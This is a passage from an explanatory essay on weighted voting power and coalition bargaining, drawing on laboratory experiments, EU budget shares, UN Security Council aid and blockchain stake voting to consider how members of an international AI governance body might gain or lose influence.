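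In another treatment, a player's chance of proposing was proportional to its votes. The nine-vote player then had only one chance in 11 of making the proposal, so it had reason to be an inexpensive partner. According to the model, others should compete for its support until it receives an offer from 90% of the 45-vote proposers, which brings its average share back to a third. In the experiment, experienced 45-vote proposers included the nine-vote player 77% of the time and the other 45-vote player 47% of the time. (Some proposals included both.)

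The researchers also tried a version in which the money halved after every failed vote. In theory, a proposer could then keep five-sixths of it, because refusing an offer would leave less to divide. Proposers' shares did rise, but by much less than predicted. Proposers were chosen at random in these experiments, so the results do not test a permanent right to propose, like the one that made member F so influential in the earlier safety-testing example.

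Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli (2004), in *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory*, found that the law also failed when players took turns stating how much they wanted until a majority's demands fitted within the total. Theory predicts that two partners will split the money equally under these rules, whatever their votes. They also tried a payment scheme closer to how a party shares gains among its members, which should have favoured Gamson's law, but shares still followed bargaining position.

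This is surprising, because parties in real coalition governments tend to receive cabinet posts roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute, as Gamson's law predicts. Fréchette and colleagues show how such a pattern can mislead. In a similar statistical analysis of their own experiment, players with more votes appeared to earn more because of those votes. Among inexperienced players, an extra ten percentage points of a coalition's votes went with nearly four extra points of the money.

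They then simulated 198 elections with players who followed the Baron-Ferejohn model exactly, and found almost the same relationship. The simulated players' votes gave them no advantage in bargaining, but players with more votes made more of the proposals, and proposers kept more. Real parliaments also tend to give the largest party the first chance to form a government. So if members with more votes receive more, that does not prove that their votes gave them an advantage in bargaining.

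### Mistaking votes for power

Some players act as if every extra vote were valuable, a mistake the economists Nicola Maaser, Fabian Paetzel and Stefan Traub call "power illusion". In their experiment, groups of five played 20 games, dividing 150 tokens in each under the Baron-Ferejohn rules. In one version, each player had one vote and a proposal needed three. In another, the players had 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 votes and a proposal needed 18. In both versions, any three players could win and no two could, so each player had 20% of the power. These two versions had 200 participants in total. A third version, with votes of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 and a threshold of seven, also gave everyone equal power.

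In the first ten games where players held from 5 to 9 votes, those with more votes demanded and earned more. When someone else made the proposal, each extra vote increased a player's earnings by roughly two tokens. In the last ten games, each extra vote instead reduced a non-proposer's earnings by roughly two tokens. Players with more votes were still more likely to reject reasonable offers, so proposers had good reason to make offers to others. The chance that a nine-vote player received an offer fell from 86% to 67%.

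In an early version of *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, Maaser, Traub and Paetzel (2017) reported strong evidence that power illusion exists. In the published version, Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) were more cautious, emphasising that the initial effects shrink or disappear with experience. A short break after ten games seemed to help, perhaps because it gave players time to think about the rules.

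Players with equal power can earn different amounts for reasons unrelated to their votes. In the Nottingham game where any two players could win, the player with three votes earned somewhat more than the average of the other two. But those two, who had equal votes, also did very differently from each other. Among pairs that split the money equally, player 2 appeared more than twice as often as player 3. Players may have favoured whoever appeared first on the screen, and later experimenters randomised the order to prevent this.

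Another experiment tested whether people can learn the value of votes on their own. In *Meaningful Learning in Weighted Voting Games* (Guerci, Hanaki and Watanabe, 2015), each participant repeatedly chose which of two four-member committees to join. The other members were fictitious, and a computer assumed that every minimal winning coalition was equally likely and split 120 points equally. In one problem, the participant had five votes in either committee and a proposal needed 14:

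- If the others had 3, 7 and 7 votes, the participant belonged to two of the three minimal winning coalitions and earned 26.7 points on average.
- If the others had 4, 6 and 7 votes, the participant belonged to three of the four and earned 30.

After 40 choices, participants made another 20 between a new pair of committees. Some never saw what they had earned, some saw their own payoffs, and some saw everyone's. People chose the better committee more often as they went on, even without seeing any payoffs. Only the group without payoff information showed clear evidence of applying what it had learned to the new problem. The researchers suggest that introspection plays a part. People who saw no payoffs could improve only by studying the votes and the threshold, whereas a run of lucky payoffs could mislead the others.

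### What transfers to a treaty negotiation

The Nottingham students bargained anonymously for small stakes, earning about £12 each. Governments have advisers who can calculate voting power, but also domestic audiences that may judge an agreement by the official percentages.

The students also had to divide a fixed sum, whereas a safety vote mainly involves I-power (influence over the outcome). They got nothing if they never agreed, but if an AI body failed to agree, the existing policy would continue, which might suit some members. The students had no outside option, while a country with its own data centres could leave and develop a model alone. The experiments are therefore more informative about dividing computing time or profits than about a yes-or-no safety vote in an emergency.

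The experiments' lesson about mistaking votes for power probably applies more widely. Students had 10 or 20 rounds to learn how much power their votes gave them, but a government may negotiate the founding treaty of an AI body only once. Its delegates would be like students in the first round unless they worked out the possible coalitions beforehand.

In the Nottingham games, each weak player had two of the seven votes, or 29%. Under free bargaining, each received 12% of the money when a proposal needed five votes, but they averaged 30% when it needed four. A negotiator in that position should have cared more about lowering the threshold by one vote than about the size of their official share.

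A delegation offered a large share of the votes should therefore recalculate its power with slightly fewer votes. If its power stays the same, it can trade the extra votes for a lower threshold, a right to make proposals or guaranteed computing time. It has to do this before signing, because afterwards the members that benefit from the threshold may be able to veto any change to it.

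## What votes, budgets and loans reveal

Nobody can observe influence directly, so researchers who test calculated voting power against real institutions measure something that influence should affect, usually money.

### Who gets the EU budget

About 80% of the European Union's budget has gone to farm subsidies and aid for poorer regions, which the Council in effect divides among its own members. Kauppi and Widgrén (2004), in *What determines EU decision making?*, compared each country's share of spending from 1976 to 2001 with its needs and its voting power. They attributed at least 60% of the spending to power politics and the rest to the EU's declared aims. When they used power measures that took into account which countries tend to agree, power explained as much as 90%.

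*Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU* (Widgrén, 2006) gives a simpler test with 46 observations, one for each member in each of four periods between enlargements. If power alone settled the budget, one extra percentage point on the Shapley-Shubik index would bring one extra point of spending. The estimate is 1.12 points, and the difference from one could be chance. The estimate falls to 1.00 once the model allows for the partnership between France and Germany, which each received about 2.9 points more than their power alone would predict.

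But large countries have more farms as well as more votes, so a test that leaves out farming counts the effect of farms as an effect of voting power. The 2004 study included farm output and income in its model, and there a point of voting power brought only 0.55 to 0.65 points of the total budget, according to *Key drivers of EU budget allocation* (Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz, 2015).

The 90% figure calls for more caution because it comes partly from a search for the best fit. Kauppi and Widgrén tried all 32,768 ways of sorting 15 members into two camps, and picking the best of so many versions would improve the fit of almost any model. However, France and Germany shared a camp in 95 of the 100 versions that best fitted the budget, which is probably a sign of real cooperation.

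Zaporozhets and colleagues extended the data to 2012, which gave them 575 annual observations. They added the nucleolus as a second measure of power and used statistical methods designed for shares, which can't fall below zero or exceed 100%. The table shows how many percentage points a country's share of the budget rises with ten extra points of power or of the EU's farm output.

| Measure of power | Method | Ten points of power | Ten points of farm output |
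|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik index | Simple regression | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Shapley-Shubik index | Designed for shares | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Nucleolus | Simple regression | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Nucleolus | Designed for shares | 1.6 | 2.4 |

With the methods designed for shares, a country half as rich as the average gets about 1.6 percentage points more of the budget than one with average income. Power has some effect in every version, but the estimated size of that effect varies by a factor of three depending on the index and method.

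For 1973 to 1985, the nucleolus assigns Britain, France, Germany and Italy 25% each and Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands nothing, although all five received money from the budget. Zaporozhets and colleagues also tried countries' raw votes, which explained the budget less well than the power indices did. This is the most direct evidence on whether calculated power is a better guide than vote share, but they mention it only in a footnote, without figures.

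In *Voting Rules and Budget Allocation in an Enlarged EU*, Kauppi and Widgrén reported that a standard index alone explains about 85% of the variation in budget shares, but any measure that ranks Germany far above Luxembourg would explain much of that variation. Voting weights changed only when countries joined or the treaties changed, so the data include few cases where a country's power changed while its size and farming stayed the same. Petróczy and Csató still cite the 90% figure, but add that the role of power may be smaller.

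### A forecast that failed

The ten countries that joined the EU in 2004 provided a harder test. Widgrén calculated from their voting power that they should cost the 15 older members €20.1 billion a year. The actual cost in 2005 was €4.0 billion. His model also predicted that Sweden would gain from the budget and Spain would pay into it, but the opposite happened.

A model based on need would also have overestimated what the new members received, because most of them were much poorer than the old ones. Widgrén cites the economist Richard Baldwin, who found that the newcomers would have received far more if the EU had treated them like older members with the same income per person.

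An earlier bargain explains the gap better than either theory. Before the newcomers could vote, the older members had agreed a spending plan for 2000 to 2006 that capped any country's receipts at 4% of its national income. Widgrén expected payments to rise towards his forecast, and pointed out that 2005 was the newcomers' first full year. But the newcomers were also at a disadvantage in negotiating the next plan, for 2007 to 2013, because without an agreement something like the old plan would have stayed in force.

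In *The Excess Power Puzzle of the EU Budget*, Kauppi and Widgrén argue that such one-off deals have lasting effects. France and Spain gained most from the arrangements then in force, while Austria, Finland, Sweden and the newest members lost most. Similarly, if an AI project divided its computing time before admitting more countries, the later members might have a fair share of the voting power but little computing time left to allocate.

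### What a Security Council seat is worth

The UN Security Council provides better evidence of cause and effect, because the same country has a vote in some years and none in others. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) studied aid to developing countries, using American figures from 1946 to 2001. US aid to a country rose by 59% when it joined the Council as a temporary member, and UN development aid to it rose by 8%.

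Membership isn't random, because regional groups nominate candidates and the General Assembly elects them. Regional powers such as Brazil serve more often than countries such as Laos. A country might therefore win a seat because it was becoming more prominent, and receive more aid for the same reason. A seat might also increase aid by drawing attention to the country's poverty.

Neither explanation fits the timing well. Aid rose sharply in the year of a country's election, stayed high for its two-year term and then returned almost at once to its earlier level. The drop at the end is the strongest evidence, because members can't stand for immediate re-election, so a country loses its vote when its term ends even if it is still prominent or poor.

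The increase was also larger in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote should be worth more. In very active years it reached 166%, according to Mother Jones' *Foreign Aid Used to Manipulate U.N. Votes*. Whether a crisis falls within a country's term is largely luck, so the kind of country that gets elected can't easily explain this pattern. Most of the UN money came through UNICEF, the children's agency, which the United States has long had great control over.

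Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found that international lenders also favoured temporary members of the UN Security Council. Their *Global Horse Trading* (2009) covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004 and finds that temporary members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes. *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) covers 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and finds that temporary members received more World Bank projects but not larger loans. Their later *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, which covers up to 314 IMF loans, finds that loans to Council members came with about 30% fewer conditions. The weakness of the participation result is that governments choose whether to borrow, so Council members may have asked for more loans because they expected easier terms.

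This evidence suggests that powerful states buy votes, but it doesn't show that a payment changed any vote, because some members may have taken the money and voted as they would have anyway. In individual cases of pressure, the United States cut aid to Yemen after Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq, and reportedly promised temporary members rich rewards for their support before the 2003 invasion.

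A temporary Security Council member's vote can be valuable for a few weeks, even though the standard indices seem to imply that it is hardly worth buying. Kuziemko and Werker cite a calculation that gives each temporary member less than 0.2% of the power, but that figure is an average over every possible vote. A government that is short of support has information about the particular vote that the index leaves out. If all five permanent members vote yes and the others are equally likely to vote yes or no, a temporary member is pivotal when exactly three of the other nine vote yes, which happens 16.4% of the time. The equivalent figure before anyone's position is known is 0.51%.

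Extra aid is a poor measure of the recipient's influence over war and sanctions. A member that sells its vote gives the buyer its I-power, meaning its say over the outcome, in return for a prize. If small members of an AI body sold their votes for chips or computing time, they might gain a lot from membership while the buyer decided which models to release. Their citizens might not share the gains, and Vreeland and Dreher have since asked whether this kind of aid helps or hurts the countries that receive it.

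### Real elections and coin tosses

Voting records don't fit the Banzhaf measure's assumption that votes are independent coin tosses. If they were, the yes vote in an electorate of a million would fall between 49.9% and 50.1% about 95% of the time, but large elections are almost never that close.

The political scientists Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi rejected the assumption for this reason in their 2004 study of American and European elections, which counts against Penrose's square-root rule. The main limit of their result is that it concerns millions of citizens choosing parties and candidates, whereas an international body consists of a few dozen governments that negotiate with one another.

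Napel, who defends a priori measures, accepts that they may help little in predicting a particular vote. He recommends them for comparing members' roles and for seeing who gains from a change in the rules. He also says that the strength of the case for the square-root rule depends on how far one believes its assumptions, or chooses to believe them on principle.

That reply works for someone drafting a treaty, but not for someone who reads a Banzhaf measure of 16% as a 16% chance of deciding the next vote. Kauppi and Widgrén's results support the same conclusion as the election data, since their model fitted the budget better once it allowed for members that tend to agree.

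### Decisions without a vote

Many institutions rarely vote. Forethought reports that the IMF's Executive Board strives for consensus and rarely takes a formal vote, and that formal votes are also rare at the World Bank. Widgrén says the same of the EU Council. With so few votes, voting power seems to have no role in these institutions' decisions.

He answers that members bargain "in the shadow of a vote". They know who would win if talks broke down, so a member that would lose has reason to accept a compromise early. IMF practice offers some support. Instead of holding a formal vote, the chair normally judges the "sense of the meeting", a position backed by directors with enough votes to win one.

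Consensus can have other causes. Forethought cites the legal scholar Stephen Zamora, who observed in 1980 that bodies with weighted votes were among the most likely to decide by consensus. He put this down to well-defined tasks, objective criteria and competent staff. If he is right, votes may be rare at the IMF simply because most of its loans are uncontroversial. His article is old, and he did not test the idea statistically.

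In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that international bodies work under two sets of rules. In ordinary times the formal rules apply, and smaller states get a real say. When a leading power has an urgent interest, it uses its access to staff, management and information to get around those rules. Other states tolerate this because it is rare and because the leading power might otherwise leave.

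Stone's evidence includes the terms of IMF loans, which are easier for borrowers that matter to the United States. He has to infer US intervention from the pattern of lending, because informal pressure leaves few records. An unusually generous loan might instead have an economic justification that isn't in the data.

The favours to Security Council members fit his account well. Joining the Council doesn't change a country's votes at the IMF, so its voting power there can't explain its better treatment. Someone with influence at the IMF must want something from that country at the UN. The results for the EU budget fit the shadow of the vote better, since the money followed calculated power more closely than it followed raw votes. Formal rights even help explain why the forecast for 2005 failed, because the older members used theirs to write the spending plan before the newcomers had any.

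### Members that can act alone

Erik Voeten, another political scientist, used game theory in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) to explain why states with a veto might approve actions they dislike. If the United States can act alone or with a few allies, blocking a resolution won't preserve the status quo, so the other permanent members may prefer a joint operation over which they have some influence.

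Suppose that one country in an AI body wants two months of safety testing for new models, its ally wants 12, and the present rule is 12. Each has a veto, so each has a Banzhaf measure of 50%. If neither can leave, the ally can keep the rule at 12.

Now suppose the first country can leave and test its models for only two months. If leaving would harm it as much as three months of delay, it will accept up to five months of testing to stay. The ally would rather have five than two, so the rule ends up between two and five. If leaving would harm the first country as much as eight months of delay, the ally could insist on up to ten, even though the votes are the same in all three cases.

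The history of the EU budget contains examples of countries gaining influence by threatening to leave. France threatened to leave the European Economic Community in 1966 and won generous farm spending. Britain obtained its budget rebate in the 1980s partly because, as Widgrén recounts, it could credibly threaten to leave. It could also formally veto a budget increase that the other members badly wanted, so this case doesn't separate the power of a threat to leave from the power of a veto.

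In 2003 the United States sought the UN Security Council's authorisation to invade Iraq, failed to get it and invaded anyway. The votes were worth lobbying for, but they didn't decide whether there would be a war. Voeten's model is less good at predicting how much a strong state will concede. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it still gave other countries part of the control over Intelsat.

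### Which account fits the leaders in AI

Voeten's account seems the best guide to a country that already has the chips, staff and models. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, by the estimate quoted earlier. It could leave a joint project and continue the work alone. An ally's veto would therefore protect that ally only to the extent that leaving would harm the United States.

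The three assets are not equally secure. Chips stay where they are, but they age, and replacing them takes equipment and components from several countries. Staff can resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A country that leaves can keep using a copied model, though rivals' models will overtake it. Allies that control part of the chip supply therefore have some influence that no voting index measures, and this influence is greater in a long dispute than over a decision due next week.

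A company is in a weaker position than a state, because its host government can regulate it, seize its chips or stop it from exporting its models. But it has the same kind of outside option as a state when it belongs to a voluntary industry body. A developer that dislikes a safety ruling could resign and release the model, unless customers, insurers or the law required membership.

Stone's account becomes more relevant once the leading country wants to keep the organisation. It would then have reason to follow the rules on most matters and override them in an emergency. That would be bad for AI safety, because the rare decisions where a leading power most wants its way might be the dangerous ones. The prospect of a vote should affect bargaining most on routine business that no member would leave over, such as dividing a shared computing budget.

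### Large holders on a blockchain

A large holder can also dominate without leaving or breaking any rules. Blockchains provide unusually detailed data on this, because many weight votes by "stake", the amount of the network's currency each voter holds. *Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studied Project Catalyst, through which holders of the Cardano network's currency decide which projects its treasury should fund.

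The most recent round examined had more than 1,600 proposals, and voters funded 12% of them. About 7,050 of the 61,092 registered accounts voted. The average account held 22 times as many tokens as the median account, and the largest held about 182 million, roughly 4% of the total.

Project Catalyst funds projects in order of the stake behind them until the money runs out. Voters can't read all 1,600 proposals, so support is spread thinly, and the last successful project in each category needed only about 7% of the stake. The largest holder could supply more than half of that, measured against all registered tokens. Project Catalyst also funded the study itself, and one large holder cast 92% of the votes in its favour.

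Large holders didn't decide every outcome. Another project won with more than 500 million tokens in favor, none of them from the largest account. Three others went unfunded because too little of the budget remained, even though the holder who voted for the study had also voted for them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no rule for turning stakes into votes can make Banzhaf power proportional to stake in every case. If one holder's stake keeps growing, that holder may become a dictator, leaving the others with no power even though they still own a stake. Otherwise, at least one other holder remains pivotal in some combination of votes, which is too much power for a share that has become tiny.

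Giving each holder votes equal to the square root of its stake reduces the largest holder's influence, but that holder can regain some of it by opening a second account. Suppose five holders have stakes of 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600, and a decision needs half the votes. If votes equal stakes, the largest holder decides every outcome alone. Square roots reduce its Banzhaf measure to 75%. If it then splits its 600 into two accounts of 300, its votes rise from 24.5 to 34.6 and its measure rises to 87.5%. It gains influence because the split creates new votes, which doesn't happen when members can only divide a fixed number of votes between names that always vote together.

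The researchers also simulated bodies of 30 to 80 voters with stakes about as unequal as the real ones. Power matched stake best when the threshold was near 50%, and a threshold of 7% made the mismatch worse. The researchers did not calculate power for the thousands of accounts that actually voted, and Catalyst ranks projects instead of applying a fixed threshold. The simulations therefore show a tendency and don't measure any particular holder's influence. There is reason to expect the same tendency in an AI project that sold voting shares freely and had low turnout.

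### Comparison with the experiments

Studies of real institutions support the main laboratory finding that calculated power is a better guide than vote share. The indices explained the EU budget better than raw votes did, and in the laboratory, students with 45 votes seldom got much more than those with nine when any two could win together. Both kinds of study also count against the extreme prediction that weak members will undercut each other until they get nothing. The weak players in the Nottingham games kept a share, and so did the five countries to which the nucleolus gave no power.

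In both the Nottingham experiments and the EU, newcomers did worse than the Shapley-Shubik index predicted, but for different reasons. The fourth player in Nottingham was an inconvenient coalition partner, while the EU's new members faced a spending plan that others had already signed. Each round of the experiments started with a new sum of money, so players had no earlier bargain to protect, and they could correct their mistakes within an hour.

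The Security Council results conflict more directly with the experiments. Temporary members of the Council received large rewards despite having almost no power on the usual index, while weak players in the laboratory earned little. The members' rewards came from outside the game, but nobody could offer the students in the experiments anything extra for a vote.

The students had no outside option, so the experiments also do not test Voeten's argument, which may matter more for AI than any other. A version that gave one player 70 of the 120 points whenever talks failed would better reflect the position of a country with its own data centres.
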